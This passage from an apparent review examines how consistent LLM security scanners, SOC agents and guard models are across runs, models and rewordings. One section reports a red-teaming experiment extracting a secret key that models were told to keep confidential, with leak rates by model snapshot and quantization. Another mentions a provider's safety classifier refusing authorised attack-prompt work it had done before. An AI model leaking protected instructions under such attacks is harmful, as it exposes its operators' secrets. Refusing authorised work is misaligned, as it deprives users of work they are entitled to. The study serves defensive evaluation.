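| gpt-4-0125-preview | 41.0% | 95.5% | 92 | 3 |
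| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 61.5% | 88.1% | 60 | 13 |

The second version missed more than three times as many hateful tweets as the first, but raised far fewer false alarms. Evertz and colleagues found that the later versions set a higher threshold for hate. For example, the first version classed a tweet crudely insulting an unvaccinated person as hate against a group. GPT-4.1 identified the insult but classed the tweet as only toxic because it did not incite violence or hatred. The researchers expect a tailored prompt could correct much of this difference.

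The experiment is weak evidence about security tools because it tests content moderation with old models. The three versions are also not successive updates of one product. Evertz and colleagues elsewhere list gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4.1 came out after the study they were repeating. The results show how much models that a paper calls "GPT-4" can differ, but a customer whose provider updates a model might see a smaller change.

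A second experiment did compare snapshots of the same model. The researchers gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 types of attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts with one snapshot and 16.1% with the next. The three snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo ranged from 1.8% to 2.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. A newer snapshot can therefore be easier to manipulate, which matters to security teams because their agents read text that attackers may have written.

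Evertz and colleagues also ran these attacks on models with different quantization levels. The version of CodeLlama 7B from Ollama, a program for running models locally, revealed the key in 14% of attempts at 8 bits and 70% at 2 bits. They conclude that strongly quantized models appear more vulnerable. Llama 2 is an exception. Its 2-bit version from Ollama revealed the key in only 1.6% of attempts, less often than any other Llama 2 version, and the heavy compression may have made it worse at repeating the key.

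The source of the model also affected the results. At 8 bits, CodeLlama revealed the key in 14% of attempts with Ollama's version and in 63% with the version from TheBloke, a publisher of quantized models. Recording only "CodeLlama 7B, 8-bit" therefore does not fully identify the model.

### What customers and operators report

Reports from tools in daily use are much less detailed. The two customers mentioned earlier noticed that repeated scans of unchanged code gave different numbers of findings, but the August 2026 paper that reports this gives it only a few sentences. Noumi and colleagues, who built the platform, attribute the difference to ordinary sampling. They don't give the counts or the number of scans, so readers can't tell how large the variation is. They also publish no precision or recall for the platform, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in the real systems it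 tests.

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes an LLM scanner that the internet infrastructure company built for its own code and has used on 128 repositories. A single run of an early version found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and the bugs it found tended to be the simpler ones. The bugs that a team misses by scanning once may therefore be the ones its own developers would also overlook.

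Cloudflare does not claim to know how many bugs its system misses, and it reports that new runs keep finding more. Since even several runs miss some bugs, a single run of the early version probably found less than half of the real ones.

Contrast Security, which sells a competing approach that monitors applications while they run, tested LLM scanners on its own code. One scan of 1.8 million lines produced 3,560 findings and cost $315 in model fees. SC Media's *AI security's cost bottleneck isn't tokens* reports that the company estimated the cost of checking those findings at $128,000, assuming half an hour per finding and an engineer's salary of $150,000 a year.

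On a 50,000-line sample, three runs of the same scanner agreed on about 17% of the findings. For Anthropic's Claude Security, the figure was 25%. Some recurring findings had a different severity each time, so a team that reviewed only the severe ones would have seen a different set after each scan. Three different scanners agreed on only 5% of findings, according to Help Net Security's *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (2026).

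A user comparing two scans would see more agreement than the 17% suggests. If the 17% is the share of all distinct findings that appeared in all three runs, a finding from one run had a 38% to 62% chance of appearing in any other given run. The chance is 38% if all the remaining findings appeared in only one run, and 62% if they all appeared in two.

### What vendors say about varying results

Vendors tend to explain variation between runs in ways that suit their products. In *FAQ*, Leano (2026) tells customers of the LLM-based scanner Xint why repeated scans differ. He calls the variation "exploratory flexibility" and compares it to a human expert approaching the same target from a slightly different angle each time. He says the core findings stay about 60–70% or more consistent, but publishes no data.

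His claims are hard to reconcile. He promises that customers can count on every scan to report an SQL injection on the login page, but he also says that 60–70% of the core findings are consistent.

Companies that sell rule-based scanners describe the same variation as a weakness. GitLab's *When to use SAST versus an LLM security scanner* (2026) warns that a model can flag or miss different vulnerabilities when it scans the same code twice. It rates conventional static analysis better on consistency and LLM review better at confirming whether a flaw is exploitable. Tenable recommends rule-based tools as the core of a security programme and models like Claude Mythos Preview for creative work that people continue to review.

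There is even less evidence than the number of reports suggests, because several describe the same few tests. A DZone article about three scans with 3, 6 and 11 findings appears to retell Semgrep's experiment, and the articles about Contrast Security all rely on that company's figures. Snyk's benchmark, in which half of the unmatched findings appeared in only one of five scans, is better documented than any of these accounts, but it took place under controlled conditions.

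How often variation in the tools' answers does harm in practice is unknown. None of these reports follows a team over months to record which unstable findings turned out to be real, or traces a breach to a flaw that a scanner reported one week and missed the next.

### Changes the operator did not choose

A security tool can change even if its users leave the prompt and settings alone, because the provider may retire the model it runs on. OpenAI plans to shut down o3, which found the kernel flaw in 8 of Heelan's 100 runs, on 11 December 2026, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. After that date, customers normally won't be able to repeat his test or keep using a scanner built on o3, though OpenAI says some may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

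OpenAI promises customers at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. However, its notice for GPT-4.1, dated 14 October 2026, gives a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, three months later. OpenAI may shut down preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It names no specific successor to gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, which is due to shut down in February 2027. Instead, it recommends "the most capable cyber model available to you", so the replacement depends on which models the customer can access.

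OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base model, so fine-tuning does not protect a tool from a shutdown. A detector fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 would stop working on 14 January 2027. Its owner could not train a replacement on OpenAI's self-service platform after 6 January, when the company stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, sets separate dates for the end of training and the end of deployment, so a team may be able to keep using a detector there after it can no longer retrain it.

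Other changes have no announced date. Cloudflare warns that providers can change the temperature, the caching and the amount of computation per answer without changing the model version. Noumi and colleagues report that the part of their platform that writes attack prompts for authorised tests refused work it had done a week earlier. Their code was the same, but the provider had changed its safety classifier. Someone reading only the results might have concluded that the target had become harder to attack.

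Changing a tool's model may also change which flaws it reports. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same open-source code and scanning framework. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Only one had been found by all three models, 20 by two models, and each of the other 100 by only one model.

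These counts imply that a team switching between the models would see, on average, only about 16% of its old findings again. The change of model probably does not account for the whole difference, since two scans with the same model can also differ substantially. To separate the two effects, Echo would need to compare disagreement between models with disagreement between repeated scans by each model.

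### When a finding disappears

As Semgrep warned, tracking software can record a missed detection as a repair. Suppose a team scans its code every week with a scanner that has a 90% chance of finding a certain flaw each time, independently of earlier scans. If nobody repaired the flaw for a year, it would disappear from the report between four and five times on average, and the software would record a fix each time.

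This also distorts the statistics that managers use. Veracode's *Why Claude Mythos Changes AppSec Research, Not Your Scanning Stack* warns that severity scores that change between scans make measurements of the time to find and fix flaws meaningless. Disappearing findings have a similar effect. In the example, the flaw would stay in the report for an average of ten weeks before it vanished, and the software would record that as the repair time although nobody had repaired anything. With a scanner that finds the flaw only half the time, the average would fall to two weeks, so the team would appear to work faster because its scanner was less reliable.

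### When a report is empty

An empty report can mean that the code is safe, that the scanner missed a flaw, or that part of the scan never ran. Cloudflare found that providers sometimes return a temporary error as ordinary text in a response marked as successful. A control program that checks only for error codes then records the empty run as completed.

Noumi and colleagues describe a similar failure in an agent system, where a sub-agent occasionally finishes without writing its expected output file and the next stage then skips a whole class of vulnerabilities. They also confirmed that PyRIT, a tool for testing language models with attacks, can record an attack as failed when it could not evaluate the attempt. This makes the tested model look safer than it is, particularly if the provider tends to block or cut off the responses in which an attack was working.

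Repeating the scan helps less than vendors sometimes suggest. At the success rate in Heelan's test, ten runs would have a more than 40% chance of all missing a real flaw, yet Leano tells customers that they can consider the security level stable if repeated scans find nothing. The sub-agent file could also go missing for the same reason in every scan, and then more scans would add no information.

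### When a new prompt changes the workload

Rewording a prompt can change how much work a scanner creates for the people who check its findings. Suppose a company has 10,000 functions, 100 of which are vulnerable. With prompt A, the scanner finds 80% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 safe ones. With prompt B, it finds 60% and wrongly flags 2%. The last row uses Contrast Security's assumption of half an hour per finding.

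| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions found | 80 | 60 |
| False alarms | 990 | 198 |
| Total to review | 1,070 | 258 |
| Precision | 7% | 23% |
| Review time | 535 hours | 129 hours |

Prompt A finds 20 more vulnerabilities but requires 406 more hours of review, or about 20 hours for each additional vulnerability. The extra review may be worthwhile for software that controls medical devices but not for an internal website.

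A team with limited time could find fewer vulnerabilities with prompt A than with prompt B. If it can review only 300 findings and can't rank them reliably, it would find about 22 of prompt A's 80 real vulnerabilities on average. With prompt B, it could review every finding and find all 60. Severity scores that change from run to run would make ranking the findings less reliable.

A test on balanced data would lead this team to choose the wrong prompt. If half the test functions were vulnerable, prompt A would have an F1 of 0.84 and prompt B an F1 of 0.74. But on the company's own code, prompt A has an F1 of 0.14 and prompt B an F1 of 0.34. A developer who adopted prompt A because of the balanced test would quadruple the review load, and the test would not have revealed this.

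### What auditors and official rules require

A company may also need consistent results to prove to others that it checks its code. GitLab says auditors rerun scanners and confirm that the results match. Aikido, another security vendor, says auditors want consistent findings over time and a clear record of what a tool detected, when and why. Both companies offer rule-based scanners, so these claims also favor their products.

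An audit that required identical results from repeated scans would be very strict. If a scanner reported 50 findings and each independently had a 99% chance of recurring, the second scan would include all 50 only about 61% of the time. Any new finding in the second scan would also break the match. An LLM scanner could therefore fail the audit even if its results were stable enough for daily work.

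Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no minimum rate of agreement between runs. Many LLM security tools probably fall outside this requirement, because the Act classes safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk but its recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity from that category.

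The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. Organisations that follow it should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, but they decide how consistent its answers need to be.

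## Tests of repetition, voting and ensembles as remedies

A team that can't make its tool deterministic can run it several times and report either everything that any run finds or only what most runs find, as in self-consistency. The team can also replace some of the repeated runs with runs of other models and apply either rule to all the answers.

### What the rules do to a single finding

Suppose that each run reports a given item with probability p, independently of the other runs. At least one of five runs then reports it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5, the same formula as pass@5. At least three of the five report it with probability

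10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that one run reports the item | Any of five runs | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Keeping every finding from repeated runs makes both real flaws and false alarms more likely to be reported. If a scanner has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a safe function in each run, keeping all findings from five runs will flag that function 41% of the time. A majority vote removes almost all such false alarms, but it also removes real flaws that the scanner rarely detects. In Heelan's test, o3 found the kernel flaw in 8% of runs. At that rate, keeping all findings from five runs would report the flaw 34% of the time, while a majority vote would report it less than 0.5% of the time.

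The second column of results also describes a majority vote on a yes-or-no verdict. If each run is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.68 for five runs and 0.85 for 25. If each run is right with probability 0.4, these probabilities fall to 0.32 and 0.15. Voting makes the tool's more frequent verdict even more likely, including when that verdict is wrong.

Voting makes a tool's answers more repeatable, but it helps least on the items where those answers vary most. For an item that the scanner reports 90% of the time, two single runs agree with probability 0.82 and two five-run votes with probability 0.98. For an item that it reports 60% of the time, the increase is only from 0.52 to 0.57. Voting can also reduce coverage. In the main experiment of *PromptAudit*, self-consistency left more than half of the samples without a verdict.

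### Keeping everything from several scans

Snyk's benchmark of small JavaScript applications provides real scans on which to compare these rules. The table adds up the results of the five configurations and separates findings that match the reference set from those that don't. The reference set came from Snyk's own static analyser. Some entries are ranges because 24 of the matching findings appeared in only some scans, and each could have appeared in anywhere from one to four.

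| Rule | Findings that match the reference set | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| One scan, on average | 139–153 | 71 |
| Any of five scans | 158 | 161 |
| At least three of five | 134–158 | 57 |
| All five | 134 | 22 |

Four extra scans added 90 findings outside the reference set and at most 19 inside it. Majority voting looks better here, since it keeps at least 85% of the matching findings and drops about two thirds of the others. But some of the discarded findings may be real flaws that the analyser missed.

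Repetition helped more on harder flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models on 95 published vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. The researchers work for AISLE, a company whose own LLM-based analyser had discovered all 95. Each model examined the affected files four times, and a larger model judged whether any of the smaller model's findings described the known flaw.

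On average, a single pass found 68% of the vulnerabilities that the same model found in four passes. The three extra passes added about 12 to 20 vulnerabilities per model. Of the vulnerabilities that a model found in any pass, it missed 62% in at least one other pass. Requiring all four passes to agree would have discarded that 62%.

Simecek and colleagues did not check whether the other findings were real, so they report no false alarm rate. After duplicates were merged, each model averaged between 3.4 and 4.1 findings for every known vulnerability it found. If each finding took half an hour to review, that would be about two hours per vulnerability, which is not much for a flaw in OpenSSL. But the test made the search easier by pointing the models to files that contained a known vulnerability. Most files in a whole repository would not contain one, so the review time per real flaw would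 probably be much higher.

### Using different models

A second model may find a flaw that the first one always misses. In *HoF-Bench*, one pass by each of the four best models found an average of 68 vulnerabilities, compared with 65 for four passes by the best model, GPT-5.6 luna. The difference is small, and Simecek and colleagues chose the four models after seeing the results. They also report that three cheap models found 70 vulnerabilities in a total of twelve passes for $66, while the four passes by GPT-5.6 luna cost $128. Some of the cheap models' advantage comes from the extra passes.

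*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* provides larger numbers for flaws that outside evidence confirmed. Its researchers ran the same scanner twice with each of 24 model configurations. Depending on the configuration, a single run found on average 68% to 91% of the flaws that the two runs found together. All the configurations combined found 265 flaws, and the best configuration, which used GLM-5.3, found 160. Only 38 of the 265 were found by just one model, so a rule that required two models to agree would have kept most of the flaws. But with this many models, two could easily raise the same false alarm.

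Combining reviewers with different roles does not help much if none of them can recognise a repaired flaw. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 several roles, including a security reviewer and a correctness reviewer, and tested the system on 100 vulnerable and 102 repaired Python samples. When a warning from either of these two reviewers was enough, the system flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable samples and 85.0% of the repaired ones. With a weighted vote among all the reviewers, it flagged 37.7% and 35.3%. The choice of rule changed how many samples the system flagged, but under both rules it flagged vulnerable and repaired samples at similar rates.

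Rajan emphasises *MultiVer*'s recall of 82.7%, slightly higher than a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model's, and argues that a missed vulnerability is worse than an unnecessary review. That argument would also justify flagging everything, which would have a recall of 100% and a higher F1 than *MultiVer* (66% compared with 61%).

A vote can also discard correct answers that only a few models give. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2025) tested ten older open-weight models on vulnerable and patched code from the Linux kernel, and counted a sample as vulnerable if at least seven models flagged it. The vote caught fewer vulnerable samples than the models did on average (179 compared with 204) but cleared more patched ones (136 compared with 102). Its total of 315 correct answers was above the models' average of 306 but below the 320 of the best model, Gemma2-27B.

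When the prompt named the flaw, the vote gave 292 correct answers, fewer than the models' average of 301. These counts do not show the 10 to 12% gain in accuracy that Zibaeirad and Vieira claim for voting. They also describe a file system flaw that only two of the ten models recognised, so the other eight would have outvoted them even at a threshold of 60%.

### The price of finding 45 of 50 flaws

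*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested 50 models on 50 published vulnerabilities, with ten independent runs per combination (25,000 in total). The model with the best single-run results found an average of 26.7 of the 50 vulnerabilities. Repeating its scans until it had at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more would cost $41. A portfolio of cheap models would reach the same target for less than $1.

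The hardest flaws can determine how many runs a model needs. If the best model had a 53% chance of finding each of the 50 flaws in a run, four runs would be enough to find 45. Suppose instead that it had a 2% chance of finding each of six flaws and about a 60% chance of finding each of the other 44. Its average would be about the same, but it would need 14 runs, because it could not reach 45 without finding at least one of the six. A cheap model that found those six easily could replace most of the extra runs.

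The researchers analysed these differences with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model has an ability, each vulnerability has a difficulty, and the chance of detection depends on the gap between them. Their version gives each model three abilities, which can matter to different degrees for each vulnerability, so one model can be better than another at detecting some vulnerabilities and worse at detecting others.

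The results also showed overdispersion, which means that they varied more than a fixed detection probability would predict. With a fixed probability p, the number of detections in n runs has a variance of np(1 − p). The researchers used a Beta-Binomial model, in which the probability itself varies around a predicted value p. The variance is then

np(1 − p) × (κ + n) / (κ + 1)

where κ (kappa) here measures how closely the actual probabilities cluster around the prediction. The researchers estimate κ at about 6.8. If they define it in this usual way, the number of detections in ten runs has 2.2 times the variance that a fixed probability would give. For a flaw with a predicted detection rate of 0.5, the chance that five runs all miss it rises from 3% to 8%. Five empty reports are therefore weaker evidence of safe code than the simpler formula suggests.

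The choice of vulnerabilities makes repetition look more useful than it would be on ordinary code. The researchers selected only flaws that models detected in some runs and missed in others. This excludes flaws that a model always finds or never finds, and more runs would not help with either. *HoF-Bench* did not apply this filter, and its ten models missed 10 of the 95 vulnerabilities in all 80 passes. Together, the passes found just over 89%, slightly less than 45 out of 50 (90%).

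The $41 and $1 figures also cover only the scanning. Contrast Security estimates that checking one finding costs about $36, so the cheap portfolio would lose its price advantage if it produced two more false alarms than the expensive model.

### Ensembles of fine-tuned detectors

A team that trains its own detectors can deliberately make them differ from one another. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* compares several ways to do this, using five open-weight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters.

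In bagging, the researchers trained five copies of one model on random samples of the training data, drawn with replacement so that each contained about 63% of the distinct examples. The copies then voted, either with their verdicts (hard voting) or with their average probabilities (soft voting). Boosting trains the copies one after another and gives more weight to examples that the previous copy got wrong. In the final vote, a copy with a weighted error rate of ε has the weight

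½ ln((1 − ε) / ε)

so a copy with an error rate of 20% counts about 3.4 times as much as one with an error rate of 40%.

Stacking trains a small additional model to combine the predictions of the five different models. The researchers also propose a variant called Dynamic Gated Stacking (DGS), which selects a model for each piece of code based on the code itself.

On Devign, where 46% of the functions are vulnerable, all these methods raised the F1 of StarCoder2-15B, the largest model. Boosting raised its recall from 65.6% to 71.1% and its precision from 56.9% to 58.6%. This was a small but real improvement, because the model found more flaws without flagging a noticeably larger share of the safe functions. However, its F1 with boosting was 64.2%, only just above the 63% that flagging every function would give.

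Voting did less well on ReVeal, the second dataset, where only about 10% of the functions are vulnerable. The counts in the table are recalculated from the published percentages. The first four rows use StarCoder2-15B, and the last two combine all five models.

| Method | Vulnerable functions found (of 228) | Safe functions flagged (of 2,046) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 71 | 104 | 35.2% |
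| Bagging, hard vote | 68 | 101 | 34.3% |
| Bagging, soft vote | 66 | 100 | 33.5% |
| Boosting | 98 | 161 | 40.3% |
| Stacking | 61 | 84 | 32.7% |
| DGS | 72 | 97 | 36.3% |

Bagging could not help much because a single detector found only 31% of the vulnerable functions, so most of them probably had less than an even chance of being found by a majority vote. For five independent detectors that each have a 31% chance of finding any given function, the majority-vote formula gives a detection rate of only 18%. Hard voting still found 30%, which suggests that the five bagged detectors mostly found and missed the same functions.

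Boosting found 27 more vulnerable functions than the single model but also raised 57 more false alarms. It focuses on misclassified examples, which made the detector flag code more often. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to review the flagged code.

The third test used vulnerable functions from BigVul and their repaired versions, and the models had to name the type of flaw. Boosting raised StarCoder2-15B's accuracy from 52.6% to 57.8%. Labelling every function safe would score about 50%, so the ensemble was still a weak detector. The stacking results are somewhat inflated, because for each dataset the paper reports the combining model with the best F1 on the test data, and that model was different for BigVul than for the other two datasets.

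Bagging and boosting each require five rounds of fine-tuning, and each normally runs five models for every scan. Boosting takes longer to train because each round depends on the errors of the previous one.

### A majority vote on security alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of self-consistency outside code scanning. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles a company's alerts. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity through a running monitoring system. An agent based on GPT-4.1 received one alert at a time, searched the surrounding records, and either dismissed the alert or passed it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to attacks.

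The researchers compared five approaches. The simplest, Direct-Prompt, makes up to three searches and then decides. ReAct makes up to five and uses each result to choose the next search. Self-consistency takes the majority decision of three ReAct investigations. The other two approaches review their own decision before submitting it. The table also includes AIDA, their own system, and the result of forwarding every alert that at least one of the five approaches would forward. The counts are calculated from the rates and totals in the paper.

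| Approach | Attacks passed on (of 225) | Harmless alerts passed on (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 134 | 1 |
| ReAct, one investigation | 109 | 15 |
| Self-consistency, majority of three | 103 | 3 |
| Any of the five approaches | 199 | 143 |
| AIDA | 218 | 12 |

Self-consistency voting removed most of the false alarms that a single ReAct investigation raised, but it missed six more attacks. Some of this difference could come from the temperature, which was 0.7 for the vote and 0.2 for ReAct. Direct-Prompt raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer attacks than either. The vote missed 31 more attacks than Direct-Prompt and used more than five times as many tokens per alert (28,002 compared with 5,075).

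The investigations often failed for the same reason, and voting cannot correct a shared error. The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing had happened, although it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One reviewing approach corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

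The five approaches missed different attacks, so keeping every alert that at least one of them passed on raised the number of attacks caught to 199. It also added 143 false alarms and required running all five.

AIDA divides the investigation among three agents. The first gathers evidence and proposes a decision. The second challenges that proposal after seeing the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning. The third then decides or asks for more evidence, and it needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. AIDA made no final decision on an attack alert without at least one successful search.

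The first agent's method of investigation contributed more to the system's performance than the extra agents did. In a test on 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 50 of 54 attacks with five false alarms, using 6,737 tokens per alert. The complete system caught the same number with one false alarm, using 36,988 tokens per alert. The difference in F1 was not statistically significant.

The test was also easier than it looks from these numbers. Two detection rules for web server errors had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that forwarded every alert from these two rules, and only those, would have beaten AIDA without using a language model. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. A second recording with different attacks provides better evidence, although it is small. AIDA caught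 19 of its 20 attacks, with two false alarms.

### When another run is worth its cost

Extra runs are easiest to justify when a team is searching for flaws and can check each report with little effort. In *HoF-Bench*, running the same scanner three more times found 12 to 20 additional vulnerabilities per model. If further runs produce mostly new false alarms, as they may have done in Snyk's small applications, the money is better spent on reviewing existing findings or on a different model.

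Voting is more useful to a team that blocks code changes automatically. If two of three runs must agree, a flaw that the scanner reports 90% of the time blocks the change 97% of the time, and a false alarm that it raises 10% of the time blocks the change only 3% of the time. But the chance of catching a flaw that the scanner reports 30% of the time falls to 22%, so the team would need another way to find such flaws.

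Neither rule helps with a flaw that the tool always misses, such as the cross-site scripting flaw that Neef and colleagues' agents failed to find in 90 runs. Unanimous runs can still be wrong, so a team can estimate how common such flaws are only by testing the tool on code with known flaws.

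## Tests of training and system design as remedies

Voting doesn't change the model, so a model that reacts to irrelevant wording will do so in every run. Developers can try to train the model to ignore such wording, or they can design the system to rely less on the model's answers.

### Training a guard model to ignore rewording

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) fine-tuned guard models to give a text and its paraphrases the same score. The score is the estimated probability that another model's response is safe, and 0.5 or more counts as safe. In one example, a guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, although both are harmless refusals.

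A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and then checked whether each one kept the original meaning. On a standard benchmark, only 64% of the sentence pairs the model accepted were close enough in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but rejected more than nine in ten valid pairs. One accepted paraphrase turned a statement that people must return to their national jurisdictions into "They should go back to their own country." A guard may be right to score these two sentences differently.

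The training needs no human labels. For each set of paraphrases, it works as follows:

1. The guard scores every paraphrase, which gives the probabilities p_1 to p_n.
2. The program converts each score to log(p / (1 − p)) and checks whether a few scores lie far from the rest.
3. It chooses a common target p̂. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the others, the target is the 25th percentile of the scores. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and otherwise about the 40th.
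4. It adjusts a small set of LoRA weights to reduce the average distance from the target:

L = (1/n) × Σ_i |p_i − p̂|

Using the mean as the target made verdicts even more stable, but it raised the scores and reduced accuracy. A guard cannot be judged on stability alone, because one that calls everything safe never changes its verdict.

The table shows six guards before and after training. A response counts as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets the opposite verdict. The last column shows the calibration error, explained below, where lower is better.

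| Guard model | Flipped, original scored unsafe | Flipped, original scored safe | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 69% → 72% | 0.28 → 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72% → 75% | 0.26 → 0.18 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 80% → 80% | 0.05 → 0.09 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 81% → 83% | 0.09 → 0.13 |
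| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48% → 49% | 0.48 → 0.42 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 48% → 49% | 0.48 → 0.44 |

Pinneri and Louizos report a 58% reduction in variability. That figure averages the flip rates of low-, middle- and high-scoring responses as if the three groups were equally large, which they almost certainly were not. One guard's flip rate of 0.06% among high-scoring responses is possible only with more than 1,500 such responses, while the smaller Llama Guard's rate of 79.49% matches 31 flips among 39 responses. If the smaller Llama Guard had 1,500 responses on the safe side and the groups kept their size, training would have removed about 17 flips on the unsafe side and added 24 on the safe side, so the total number of flips may have risen.

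The training made verdicts more consistent without lowering average accuracy, which rose by 1.6 percentage points. But ShieldGemma's accuracy stayed below 50%, so making its answers more consistent is of little use. The training also helped unevenly on styles it had not included, such as legalese and pirate talk. The larger Granite Guardian reversed its verdicts more often on these styles after training, except among responses it had confidently scored as unsafe.

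The experiment changed the text being judged but not the guard's instruction. A code scanner whose answers change with the wording of its prompt template would need training on reworded instructions, which this study did not test.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This matters to a team that acts automatically on confident verdicts and sends the rest to a person. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts n verdicts into groups B_m by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

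ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Suppose a filter gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 with 70% confidence, of which 28 are right. The first group is 15 points overconfident and the second is exactly calibrated, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found average calibration errors above 0.10 in all nine guards they tested, mostly because the guards were overconfident. A guard could score well on detection and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts designed to get past safety measures, for example, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 0.35.

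Temperature scaling corrects the confidence after training. It uses the same idea as the sampling temperature but applies it to the reported probability. If p is the original probability and z = log(p / (1 − p)), the new probability is

p_T = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. With T at 5, the value chosen for both untrained Llama Guard models, the two refusals above would score 0.69 and 0.48 instead of 0.98 and 0.41. These scores are much closer, but one refusal still counts as safe and the other as unsafe. Dividing z by a positive number never changes its sign, so temperature scaling can't remove any flips at a threshold of 0.5.

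Pinneri and Louizos prove this themselves, yet they also present temperature scaling as a way to improve consistency, citing a drop in the larger ShieldGemma's flip rate among middle-scoring responses from 50% to 3%. That rate fell only because scaling moved other responses into the middle group, and no verdict changed. Scaling did improve calibration, reducing the larger Llama Guard's error from 0.26 to 0.17, and to 0.12 when combined with consistency training. A team that blocks at a threshold other than 0.5 needs to reset it after scaling, because a response that scored 0.98 might no longer reach 0.9.

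In the more recent *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) built calibration into the training. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as different kinds of input, including a user's prompt, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions, and trained a small guard to treat all versions of a case alike. Training penalized the guard when its confidence in one version differed from the average probability it gave to the right answer for the other versions, and penalized too much confidence more than too little. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar kinds of input, the calibration error fell by an average of 35 points and F1 rose by 45. The original guard had a lot of room for improvement, since its F1 on one benchmark rose by more than 60 points and so must have started below 40%.

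*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that hides parts of a text and compares how well it can restore them when it assumes the text is safe and when it assumes the text is unsafe. Its calibration error was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard. The paper also shows that moving the words "credit card details" within a request can reverse a conventional guard's verdict, and reports that the new method is less sensitive to position. The method is slower than a guard that outputs one word because it has to process each text several times under both assumptions.

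Even perfect calibration would not guarantee stable verdicts, because calibration describes averages over many texts. Suppose a guard gives every verdict with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. If its errors on two wordings of the same text are independent, the two verdicts will differ for 32% of texts (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

### Leaving fewer decisions to the model

A developer can also have ordinary code make some of the model's decisions, which raises the upper limit on how often two runs can follow the same path. Noumi and colleagues describe doing this in their penetration-testing platform. Code sorts the files by rule before any model receives them, so every later step starts from the same list. The program also limits the number of turns each agent can take and checks the structure of each internal answer. If a sub-agent finishes without writing its output file, code writes an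 empty record with an error note. The report then shows that the test failed to run, where it might otherwise have shown a clean result.

The platform also standardizes findings. A program merges duplicates, sorts the findings in a fixed order, and normally takes the severity from a table instead of from the model. Two runs that describe the same flaw in different words can then produce the same entry. The table would correct the changing severity ratings that Contrast Security saw, if the model names the same type of flaw each time. Standardizing findings cannot recover a flaw that one run missed. Noumi and colleagues also acknowledge that agents sometimes give one flaw several identifiers, which the merging step only partly catches.

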